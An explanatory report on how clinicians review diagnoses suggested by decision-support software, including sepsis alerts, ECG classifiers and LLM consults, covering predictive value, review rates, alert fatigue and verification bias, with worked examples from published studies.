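# How clinicians review and act on diagnoses suggested by software, and what evidence they require

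## How software links patient data to a diagnosis

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Its most widespread forms concern drugs, such as a warning that two medicines interact. A smaller branch concerns diagnosis. This software reads the electronic health record (the digital file of a patient's notes, results, medicines and diagnoses) and links something in it to a disease that would explain it. A clinician then confirms or rejects this suggested diagnosis. Some systems show suggestions without being asked, which are called alerts, while others wait until a clinician asks.

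Software has linked patient data to diagnoses for about fifty years. According to *The iOSC3 System*, researchers in the early 1970s built AAPHelp for acute abdominal pain, INTERNIST-I for internal medicine and MYCIN for blood infections. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the programs of that decade as slow and poorly connected to other systems. For a long time, someone also had to type in the patient's data by hand, but electronic records removed much of that work. In 2020, the overview judged that systems that learn patterns from data were still not widely used. By mid-2024, a chain of Kenyan clinics had a button in its patient record that ran a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read notes and write diagnoses with reasons.

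### One suggestion, step by step

MedGuard, a commercial program at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, links each drug to the disease it treats. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) followed the program through 2023 in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*.

When a doctor writes an outpatient prescription, MedGuard takes its drugs and diagnoses, along with the patient's age and sex and the doctor's specialty. It looks up each pairing of drug and diagnosis in a table that its makers derived from 1.3 billion prescriptions in Taiwan's national insurance database. If nothing on the prescription or in the chart justifies a drug, the program flags it. For example, it flags azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system, when the only diagnoses are type 2 diabetes, insomnia and necrotising fasciitis (a severe soft-tissue infection). MedGuard then ranks the diagnoses that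 usually accompany the drug in similar patients and shows them in an alert. The doctor can click one to add it to the record, type in a different diagnosis, or press "Cancel" or "Decline", and the program stores the response.

Over the year MedGuard checked 438,558 prescriptions and flagged 10,006 of them (2.28%). Doctors accepted at least one suggestion on 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions. Counting single suggestions instead gives 46.42%, so it matters which of the two a vendor quotes. And an accepted suggestion need not be a discovery. The diagnosis that doctors accepted most often was ordinary high blood pressure, and a doctor who prescribes a blood pressure drug presumably knew about the condition and had not written it down. Liu and colleagues measured whether doctors accepted the diagnoses, which is a different thing from whether the diagnoses were right. (The maker, AESOP Technology,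 also appears among the authors' affiliations.)

Many suggestions come from software that runs outside the record system and exchanges messages with it. *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health data standards body HL7, defines this exchange. When a clinician opens a chart or signs an order, for example, the record system sends the outside service the data it has requested. The service should respond in about half a second with a "card" containing a summary of under 140 characters, a source, an urgency level and often a button for accepting the suggestion. If the clinician accepts or dismisses the card, the record system can report that to the service, along with any reason the clinician gave. It reports nothing if the clinician ignores the card, partly because someone may still act on it later. A vendor that relies only on this feedback therefore has no direct count of ignored suggestions.

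A card is only one form of display. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists pop-ups that block the screen until somebody responds, scores on a dashboard, worklists of high-risk patients, ready-made order sets, and messages to a particular team.

### Four kinds of system

Sutton and colleagues divide decision support into programs that follow rules written by people and programs that find patterns in data. For diagnosis, a finer division by input and output is useful.

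A rule compares an existing measurement with a threshold. *A Randomized Trial Evaluating Automated Notifications for the Identification and Treatment* (Batchelor, Lindman and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule for severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The rule applies when an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) shows a valve area of 1.0 cm² or less and at least one sign of obstructed flow, such as a mean pressure gradient of 15 mm Hg or more. If the measurements conflict, a person reviews the case before any notice goes out. The notice gives the patient's name, the findings and the steps that guidelines recommend. It goes to the clinician who ordered the scan or, for inpatients, to a cardiologist where there is one. Anyone can check this kind of link in seconds by comparing the numbers in the report with the thresholds. The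 report also already contains the evidence of disease, and the danger is that nobody follows it up.

A statistical risk score combines many entries from a patient's record into a number for how likely the patient is to have, or soon develop, a condition. Hospitals use such scores for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One problem is that the record also contains traces of what clinicians already suspect. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model had a reported success rate of 87% in identifying high-risk patients, but this fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. However, the developers of TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins, delayed its alerts until the patient had symptoms that a clinician could verify, and *Human–machine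 teaming is key to AI adoption* gives this as a likely reason doctors trusted it.

An image or signal classifier takes a raw recording, such as an X-ray or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity), and estimates the probability of a disease that a doctor may not be able to see in the recording. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested one on hospital inpatients in Taiwan. It uses the ECG to estimate the probability of low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 50% or less of its blood with each beat. If the probability is above a set threshold, the doctor gets an on-screen alert. The doctor then needs an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) to check the result, because examining the ECG more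 closely will not usually confirm it or rule it out.

An LLM consult takes the notes more or less as written and returns prose. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied the Kenyan system, which Penda Health runs in 16 clinics. The clinician presses a button and chooses one of four prompts, and the software sends the visit's data, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns text on possible diagnoses, gaps in the history, tests and treatment, which the clinician can use or disregard. In one visit, a 25-year-old woman's only diagnosis was acute rhinitis (an inflamed nose). The model pointed to signs of anaemia in her blood count and proposed iron deficiency, which the clinician added to the final notes. Some doctors consult an LLM without this integration. The German trainees in *Artificial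 intelligence and clinical reasoning* described asking for diagnoses they had not thought of, typically after drawing up their own list.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, sort systems by how people and software divide the work. The software may assist or act as a second reader, sort cases by urgency, or propose an answer for a person to verify. In human-in-the-loop review, a person must judge the output before it affects care. Of the 140 studies they collected, 88 dealt with interpreting diagnostic data. Across all 140, researchers mostly measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes.

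### DiagLink: findings and diseases on one graph

A doctor cannot inspect how a classifier or an LLM links findings to a disease, because the link is inside the model. DiagLink, a research prototype, draws the link on the screen (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *DIAGLINK*). It combines an LLM with a knowledge graph, a network whose points (nodes) are diseases, symptoms and drugs and whose lines (edges) are known relations between them. Its graph, PrimeKG, has roughly 130,000 nodes, about 17,000 of them diseases, and 4 million edges.

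The patient answers questions in a chat. The LLM turns the answers into a structured history, drafts its own list of diagnoses and then picks out the symptoms. The software matches each symptom to the node closest in meaning and drops any symptom without a close enough match. Every disease one edge away from a matched symptom becomes a candidate, with the score

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{s}\frac{1}{\text{dist}(d,s)}$$

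where dist(*d*, *s*) is the number of edges on the shortest path between disease *d* and symptom *s*. Take a patient with three symptoms. A disease with direct edges to two of them and a two-edge path to the third scores 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. A disease with one direct edge and two three-edge paths scores about 1.7.

This score is a crude measure of likelihood because it ignores how common each disease is and counts a vague symptom, such as tiredness, as much as a distinctive one. But it is only used to produce a shortlist. The graph's three best candidates are added to the LLM's own. The LLM then rereads the history alongside the graph's information on each disease, rates each disease from 0 to 10, and passes the top three to the doctor.

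The doctor sees the history, the graph and the written reasoning side by side. They can expand the path from a symptom to a disease, and can revise or reject any diagnosis before signing. Medical experts can also correct the graph, and the software records the reviewer and date of each change. A trail from a claim back to the record entry or publication it is based on is called provenance.

Zhou and colleagues tried DiagLink with 12 doctors and 12 volunteers who played patients. The doctors' top three diagnoses included an acceptable one in 11 of 12 cases, against 9 of 12 when they had the same LLM and graph as separate tools, and the average consultation fell from 18.6 to 7.8 minutes. The saving in time is large. Two extra cases out of twelve is very little evidence on accuracy. The one miss is worth knowing about. The patient's lungs had scarred because of nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic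 that she took every night and could not name. DiagLink offered three other causes of scarring, and the doctor, after reflection, put down the same three. (It did also advise finding out what the antibiotic was.)

### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag. A clinician who sees a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which neither sensitivity nor specificity measures.

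Suppose software screens 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 990 | 1,075 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 8,910 | 8,925 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,075 flags, 85 are right, or about 8%, so a clinician has to open twelve or thirteen to find one real case. The share is this low, even though the software is not especially bad, because 99% of the patients don't have the disease and the software wrongly flags 10% of those. If 10% of the patients had the disease, the same software would produce 850 true flags and 900 false ones, and 49% of flags would be right. A predictive value measured in one group of patients therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

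*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* cites a model that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, from ECGs with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. In a population where one person in 500 had the disease, fewer than 2% of the people the model flagged would have it.

Predictive values from real use often look much higher. In the trial by Tsai and colleagues, the software flagged 629 patients in the alert group. Of these, 231 had an echocardiogram, and 79 of those had a low ejection fraction, a predictive value of 34.2%. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* puts the equivalent figure in an earlier trial at about 19.5%. Part of the difference arises because heart disease is more common among hospital inpatients. But 398 flagged patients did not have the scan, and doctors probably chose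 the patients who already worried them. If none of the 398 had the condition, the true value would be 12.6%. The error that comes from measuring accuracy only in the cases someone chose to check is called verification bias. *Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* cautions that the same bias may affect the results of a programme that found a rare heart disease in 24 of 50 flagged patients, because only some of the eligible patients had the confirmatory test.

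### Where suggestions get lost

A right flag helps nobody unless it gets through several further steps. The software generates the suggestion, the record system shows it, a clinician opens it and judges it, and then somebody acts, by ordering a test, starting a treatment or amending the record. The share of generated suggestions that lead to action is the product of the rates at each stage:

$$\frac{\text{acted on}}{\text{generated}}=\frac{\text{shown}}{\text{generated}}\times\frac{\text{opened}}{\text{shown}}\times\frac{\text{judged}}{\text{opened}}\times\frac{\text{acted on}}{\text{judged}}$$

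Invented but unremarkable rates of 90%, 60%, 80% and 50% multiply to 21.6%. At those rates, about 18 of the 85 correct flags above would lead to anything. The product of the first three rates (43% here) is the review rate, the share of generated suggestions that a clinician opens and answers.

In practice, clinicians can respond to software much less often. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. False alarms and workload were among the reasons. At the Kenyan clinics, clinicians called up the LLM in 46.8% of visits. In 62% of the records that physicians later reviewed, its advice had not changed the notes.

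Doctors may also act after a suggestion for reasons that have little to do with it. Tsai and colleagues ran the same classifier on a control group whose doctors saw no alerts. In that group, 248 of the 583 patients rated high-risk had an echocardiogram anyway, a slightly larger share than in the alert group. The alerts seem to have changed which patients doctors chose to scan, since the scans confirmed 79 cases in the alert group and 50 in the control group.

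Researchers also tested the aortic stenosis rule in a randomised trial that covered leaking mitral valves too. ACC's *ALERT* (2026), a report from the American College of Cardiology, gives the results after 90 days. When clinicians received notices, 13% of their patients had a valve procedure and 23% saw a specialist team, compared with 10% and 18% when they did not. So the notices raised both rates by a few percentage points. More patients died in the notified group, 43 against 18 (from 1,137 and 879 echocardiograms), and ACC does not explain the difference.

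An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a suggestion, and overriding any of the 990 false flags would be correct. Liu and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and 29.4% to 100% of those overrides were appropriate. An override rate by itself is therefore almost no help in judging whether the clinicians or the software were right.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it did not flag. In the worked example, a doctor could show it by treating one of the 990 people flagged wrongly as ill because of the flag, or by no longer looking for the disease in the 15 patients the software missed. This is a practical concern because 67 of the 115 harmful LLM recommendations that reviewers found in the Kenyan records reached the final notes in whole or in part. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means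 accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. Counting correct answers is a poor test of this, because a clinician who rejected every flag in the example would be right about 92% of them but would miss all 85 flagged patients who had the disease.

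## Why many suggestions are never opened or answered

Clinicians may leave a suggestion unopened because they have no time, or because they have seen too many false flags to bother. The flag may also reach the wrong person or arrive at the wrong time. Some software produces nothing until a clinician asks, and a clinician who feels sure of the diagnosis has little reason to ask. The review rate shows what share of suggestions go unreviewed, but it is harder to tell how much each cause contributes, because logs usually record that a suggestion wasn't opened but not why.

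### Software that waits to be asked

Researchers ran SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several LLMs, for four weeks in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which were published in *Nature Medicine*. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

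The length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, a difference that may be due to chance (P = 0.077). Low use makes these results hard to interpret. If a tool saves 20 minutes each time a doctor opens it, but doctors open it for only half of their patients, the average saving is 10 minutes, which a small study can easily miss. The trial is therefore decent evidence that SHAKED, as doctors used it, made little difference to how fast patients moved through the department, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if doctors used it for every patient.

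The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If a doctor opens the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift (odds of 1.5) and the effect is constant, the odds after four hours are 1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40, or 29% of patients. After eight hours, the doctor opens it for about 10%.

Yesil attributes the collapse in use to fatigue. That could explain the fall within a shift, although departments may also get busier as the day goes on. It doesn't obviously explain the fall over four weeks, since shifts were presumably no longer in the last week than in the first. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors found that the advice was mostly appropriate but mostly things they already knew. They did keep using SHAKED for some purposes, and the odds of use were about three times as high during radiology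 consultations.

At the Penda Health clinics in Kenya, by contrast, use of the LLM rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed all 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024 and found that clinicians used the LLM in 56,050 of them (21.7%).

It isn't clear why use rose in one place and fell in the other, but Penda did some things that probably helped. Staff were sceptical at first, and some feared that the LLM would replace them. Penda trained them repeatedly (one clinician recalled more than three sessions), and colleagues helped each other. Clinicians also complained that the original answers, which ran to several paragraphs and usually included a teaching point, were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a prompt that returned at most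 one paragraph of practical steps. Clinicians chose this short version for 61% of their 75,519 requests and the long one for 15%.

The researchers also interviewed staff about when they used the LLM. Eighteen said they used it for many tasks, ten used it occasionally to confirm a decision, and six kept it for complex or unclear cases. Nine said it could lengthen a consultation, while thirteen said it saved them the time of looking for a colleague to ask. Sometimes the internet connection was too poor to use it.

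Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will not use a tool they have to ask for, even when it would have helped. This is plausible, but their data can't show how often it happens, because the logs recorded whether a clinician used the LLM but not why, and the researchers did not check the unassisted visits for missed diagnoses. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, also cite some contrary evidence from earlier work, in which clinicians were generally good at recognising problems at or beyond the limits of their expertise.

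That is reassuring about cases that feel difficult, but clinicians can also miss a diagnosis in a case that feels easy. The young Kenyan woman with an inflamed nose and unnoticed anaemia seems to have been one of these, and a clinician who saved the LLM for complex patients would never have asked it about her. Penda designed the next version to address this problem, and researchers tested that version in a randomised trial.

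### The time it takes to open every flag

Software that shows its suggestions unasked avoids the problem of overconfidence, at least in part. But each flag now takes time from someone who didn't request it. Take the 1,075 flags in the earlier worked example, of which 85 were right. At three minutes each they take 3,225 minutes, or about 54 hours. If they arrive over a year, a clinician can review them in about an hour a week. If they all arrive in one week, they are more than a full-time job. (Three minutes is an assumption, and probably too low for any flag that sends the doctor through old notes.)

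What the clinician gets in return depends on the positive predictive value:

$$\text{minutes per correct flag}=\frac{\text{minutes per flag}}{\text{positive predictive value}}$$

In the example, doctors spend 38 minutes (3 ÷ 0.079) reviewing flags for each patient who has the disease. If half of the flags were right, they would spend six minutes. Thirty-eight minutes is well worth it to find an early cancer that nobody else would have found, but not if the disease is mild or the usual tests would have found it the next day. It can be sensible to leave flags for such diseases unopened, so a low review rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

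Clinicians can't tell which flags are correct without opening them. After enough false or useless flags, they tend to respond less to all of them, including the correct ones, a pattern known as alert fatigue. Sepsis alerts have a poor record for accuracy. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test of a widely used commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, in which only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

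Repeated alerts can annoy clinicians as much as wrong ones do, and can waste their time even when correct. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* draws on interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital that had replaced an older, rule-based sepsis alert. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted another lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) whenever the physician opened the chart, even if somebody had already recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The other clinicians also complained that it kept appearing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear.

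An alert can also come at a bad moment. In emergency departments, doctors seem to respond poorly to alerts early in a case, when they have the most information to absorb, and to prefer sources they can consult when they choose. They become more receptive later, once they are considering fewer possibilities. So a doctor might not respond to a correct alert that they would have answered half an hour later.

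### Reaching doctors about possible cancers

Doctors fail to respond even to messages that are mostly right, so false alarms can't be the whole explanation. In the 2010s, Murphy and colleagues developed electronic triggers for delayed diagnosis of lung, colorectal and prostate cancer. These rules search health records for a worrying finding with no follow-up, such as blood in a stool sample and no colonoscopy afterwards.

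The triggers were far more precise than most sepsis alerts. *Using Electronic Data to Improve Care of Patients*, a project report from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports positive predictive values of 58.3% to 70.2%. It estimates that four triggers could find 1,048 delayed or missed follow-ups a year at the study sites, and 47 high-grade cancers. At three minutes per flag, finding all 1,048 would take roughly 75 to 90 hours, or four to five minutes for each real delay. Review time therefore yields much more than in the worked example, even before counting the cancers.

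Murphy's team then tested the triggers in a randomised trial with 72 primary care providers and 1,256 patients. According to AJMC's *Study Shows Promise for EHR Based Algorithm in Reducing Cancer Diagnostic Delays*, someone reviewed the flagged records by hand before the team emailed the doctor and, if necessary, telephoned. For patients flagged by the colorectal trigger, the median time to diagnostic evaluation was 104 days when doctors received these messages and 200 days when they did not.

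Secure emails led to follow-up in only 41 of 369 cases (11.1%). The team telephoned about the other 328, and 225 of them (68.6%) then had follow-up. Eleven cases went to the clinic's director, which led to follow-up in 5. In total, 271 of the 369 patients had follow-up, and about a quarter still had none.

This isn't a fair comparison of email with telephone, since every doctor got the email first and some who acted after the call might have acted anyway. But the callers handled only cases where the email had failed, which should have lowered their success rate. The gap between 11% and 69% is hard to explain unless the call itself made a large difference. And because a person had already checked the records, false flags can't have been the main reason doctors ignored these messages. More likely, the emails sat among dozens of others, or the doctors meant to deal with them later.

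*Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, also concludes that doctors' failure to respond reduced the benefit of the triggers and made a back-up necessary. Making 328 telephone calls is a lot of work for one research team, and would be a greater burden for a clinic that runs the triggers every year.

### How TREWS got answers to most of its alerts

According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians typically respond to only 6% to 45% of a system's alerts unless a hospital employs dedicated staff to handle them. TREWS, the sepsis system from Johns Hopkins, had a much higher response rate. Between April 2018 and March 2020, it screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals and flagged 31,591 of them. Clinicians recorded a judgement on whether the patient had sepsis in 89% of the flagged encounters. Because sepsis needs fast treatment, an answer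 the next day is of limited use. Clinicians answered 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours.

TREWS collected these answers without interrupting anyone. An icon appeared in the clinician's list of patients, and clicking it opened a page in the patient's record. The page showed why the system had raised the alert, the estimated risks and which sepsis treatments the patient had already received. The clinician could then enter a judgement there. A nurse could look at an alert first and pass it to a doctor if there were signs of infection or confusion.

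The developers also explained the tool to clinicians at each hospital, recruited some of them as local champions, and monitored how many alerts it would generate before showing any to clinicians. They ran a pilot with a small group of users before switching it on everywhere, and kept tracking responses every week. The 89% therefore can't be credited to the icon alone, and another hospital that bought the same software might not get the same response. US hospitals also have to report on their sepsis care to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, which gives staff a reason to take sepsis flags seriously that they don't have for most diagnoses.

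The developers examined what predicted a prompt answer to alerts for 3,775 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any order for antibiotics. Clinicians answered 3,035 of these alerts within three hours. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely to do so than those on the wards, after adjustment for other factors. Clinicians who had recently answered another TREWS alert were also 22% more likely to answer within three hours. Practice may make the alert easier to deal with, or some clinicians may just be more inclined to answer alerts.

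Patients over 70 were more likely to get a timely answer, and so were patients whose alert came between 7 am and 3 pm. When a unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, timely answers became less likely. A large number of recent admissions, however, made no clear difference. If clinicians had ignored alerts only because they were busy, one would expect admissions to matter too, so this is some evidence that alert fatigue is a separate problem. (Admissions over three hours are a crude measure of how busy a unit is, so it isn't strong evidence.)

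Patients also seemed to do better when clinicians responded promptly. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but clinicians chose which alerts to confirm instead of being assigned them. They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. Such patients are harder to treat and may die more often however clinicians respond to the alert. A unit with enough staff to answer alerts quickly might also give better care in general.

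The researchers adjusted for severity and other differences they could measure, but *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cautions that unmeasured ones may remain. The result is an association, so it can't show how many deaths faster review would have prevented. It is consistent with prompt review saving lives, and earlier treatment is a plausible mechanism, since patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly also had their antibiotics ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner. Johns Hopkins and two of the developers have a financial interest, because they are entitled to revenue from licensing the technology to a company, Bayesian Health.

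### Sepsis trials since then

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two later trials that assigned the alerts at random. In one, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with an early warning flag in the record plus an automatic message to a pharmacist. The flag and message cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The trial didn't test the flag and message separately, but also alerting a pharmacist is an obvious way to reduce the risk that nobody acts on the warning. The other trial, at a Thai hospital, found a smaller effect: 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, against 60.1% without it.

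*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger trial, with about 60,000 patients in five Saudi hospitals. Wards switched in random order from silent alerts, which staff were not meant to see, to visible ones. The system raised an alert when a patient had two of three warning signs, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The alert went to both the nurse and the doctor. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, the hospitals trained ward staff and expected them to acknowledge it.

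Doctors acknowledged alerts for 72.3% of the patients who triggered one on wards where alerts were visible, and nurses for 73.4%, according to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive-care research. But only 14.2% of these patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10.3% on wards where alerts were silent. Intravenous fluids were given to 14.4%, compared with 6.8% on the silent wards. Many patients may not have needed either, because the rule that triggered the alerts was crude. Still, acknowledging an alert shows little more than that somebody saw it, so a review rate based on acknowledgements will overstate how many patients were properly reassessed.

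The effect on deaths is disputable. In the raw figures, 3.2% of patients died in hospital on the wards with visible alerts and 3.1% on the others. After statistical adjustment, the risk was 15% lower with visible alerts. Some adjustment was necessary because wards switched to visible alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had Covid-19 on admission, against 5.2% in the other group. But the whole benefit depends on that adjustment being correct. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) also reports signs of harm: more emergency resuscitation calls, more patients starting kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics.

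Evidence from the English health service is also mixed. *Digital innovation in healthcare* compares deaths before and after three hospital groups introduced sepsis screening tools. Mortality fell significantly in two of them, after adjustment for existing trends. Each group used a different algorithm, so it's unclear whether the alerts, the staff's response to them or something else explains the result. Other research there found that alerts worked better when they were unobtrusive and did not compete with several other alert systems, and when an emergency outreach team was available around the clock.

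### An unanswered flag is not a rejected one

When a clinician reviews a patient's data and rejects a flag, a colleague can later compare that judgement with what happened to the patient. This isn't possible when a flag goes unanswered, because the clinician may never have seen it, may have read it and disagreed, or may have agreed and begun treatment without recording anything in the alert, as TREWS allowed. A hospital that counts all unanswered flags as overrides may conclude that its clinicians distrust the software when many of them have never read its suggestions.

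The two also call for different remedies, and the TREWS data show how far apart they can be in size. These are the patients who, looking back, did have sepsis:

| | Patients | Share of all with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Had sepsis | 9,805 | 100% |
| TREWS raised a flag | 8,033 | 82% |
| A clinician answered the flag | about 7,600 | 77% |
| A clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 55% |

About 400 of these patients had a flag that nobody answered, and about 2,200 had a flag that clinicians answered and rejected. Better delivery could have helped only the 400. For the rest, we need to know what clinicians saw when they opened the alert and why it didn't persuade them. Some rejections may have been correct at the time, because clinicians using TREWS were judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and sepsis can develop later. At the health system where staff acknowledged 13% of the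 Epic model's alerts, more alerts were almost certainly lost because staff never acknowledged them than because staff rejected them. Improving the explanation inside the alert would have done little for the other 87%.

Studies that count only opened suggestions leave out the correct ones that clinicians never open. If clinicians open 43% of all flags, regardless of which are correct, they will open about 37 of the 85 correct flags in the worked example. If they accept 30 of those, a study of opened flags will report that they accepted 81% of correct suggestions, even though they accepted only 35% of all the correct suggestions the software generated.

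Clinicians probably don't open flags at random, so verification bias is also a risk. Ratings have the same weakness. At Penda, 99.5% of the ratings clinicians gave the LLM were positive, but they rated only 31% of its answers and didn't ask for one in nearly four-fifths of visits. A clinician who found the tool useless and stopped using it after a week would have little effect on the 99.5% figure.

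A trial can exclude unanswered alerts by design. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024) tested whether automated alerts helped a hospital complete the recommended early steps of sepsis care. Patients entered the trial only when a clinician acknowledged a first alert and indicated that sepsis was likely. This is a reasonable way to study what happens after a clinician suspects sepsis, but it leaves out every patient whose first alert nobody acknowledged. A missed diagnosis is most likely to go uncorrected in those patients.

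## Checking a suggestion against the patient's record

A clinician who opens a suggestion usually checks the patient's record first, since the suggestion came from something in it. Suppose software suggests chronic kidney disease for a 70-year-old woman because a blood test put her eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, at 52. Anything below 60 is low, but chronic kidney disease is by definition present for at least three months, so a single result can't establish it.

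### What a doctor looks for

The doctor needs to see the result with its date and source, along with the results before and after it. An eGFR of 52 at a routine check last week is stronger evidence than the same number from a hospital stay two years ago, when the patient was dehydrated after days of vomiting. If her eGFR was back at 75 a month later, that counts against the diagnosis, and a display that shows only the lowest value would hide that recovery. If nobody has tested her urine for protein, the other main sign of kidney damage, the doctor shouldn't treat the missing result as normal. A specialist may also have already explained the low value in a letter, for example as the effect of a drug that distorts the test.

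Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians about this kind of reasoning and interviewed four. The physicians rated the importance of earlier visits at 4.46 out of 5, and their use of trends at 3.74. One resident described reasoning from what was missing, such as improvement on a treatment that should have worked. A cardiology trainee described piecing together a patient's history from several hospitals with different record systems. The study relied on the doctors' own accounts and did not observe them at work, so it is better evidence of what they think they should check than of what they check in practice.

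Physicians surveyed by Yi and colleagues also said that notes tend to preserve conclusions but leave out uncertainty and the alternatives they considered. Software can't recover this missing information by reading the notes more carefully. If a doctor considered kidney disease last spring, decided against it and wrote nothing down, the software would raise it again as if it were new. One resident wanted AI tools that keep unresolved questions visible and bring up contradictions between visits. This would help, but only where somebody had recorded the question.

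### How software points to its evidence

The simplest method is to show the relevant passages from the record next to the suggestion. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a tool for heart failure that extracts information under headings chosen for that disease, then summarises it. Physicians answered questions about real patients using either these summaries or ordinary chart review. Access to the summaries did not significantly shorten the task overall. Frequent users of the summaries finished faster, but this may have been for other reasons.

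A summary can also link each statement to the note behind it, so that the doctor can open the original note and read the sentences around the quoted one, though this still takes time. epocrates, a medical reference and news service, describes a ten-week pilot of such a tool, MedAgentBrief, on a general medicine ward at Stanford. The software drafted a discharge summary (the account of a hospital stay that goes to the next doctor), refined it, checked it for invented content and emailed it overnight to the doctor in charge. In what appears to be the same pilot, TechTarget reports an average saving of 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not significant, although nearly a third of the clinicians estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes.

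Software can look up laboratory results and medicines directly because the record stores them in tables. *Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a system that turns a written claim into a database query. The LLM receives only the medical concepts in the claim and the layout of the database, never the patient's records. For the claim that the woman's eGFR has been low for three months, a good query would return every eGFR result with its date. The doctor could check those rows without understanding the query. This works well for kidney disease, but it helps less with a diagnosis that depends on what a doctor heard or felt during an examination.

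### VeriFact: checking each claim automatically

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses software to check any text about a patient against the patient's record. An LLM splits the text and every note in the record into separate claims. For each claim in the text, the software retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the record, with the date and type of the note each came from. The LLM then compares the claim with those facts and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" (the record contradicts it or backs only part of it) or "Not Addressed" (the record doesn't mention it). It also writes a reason for each label.

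In one example, an LLM had summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts. VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and found support for 27. One of the other three was that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, he needed the tube for a procedure. A tired reader could easily miss this error, because the man did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

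To test the software, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians judging each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, one person would need more than an hour to check the 30 claims about the man with infected bile ducts. Hospitals are unlikely to pay for that routinely, which is a strong reason to automate it.

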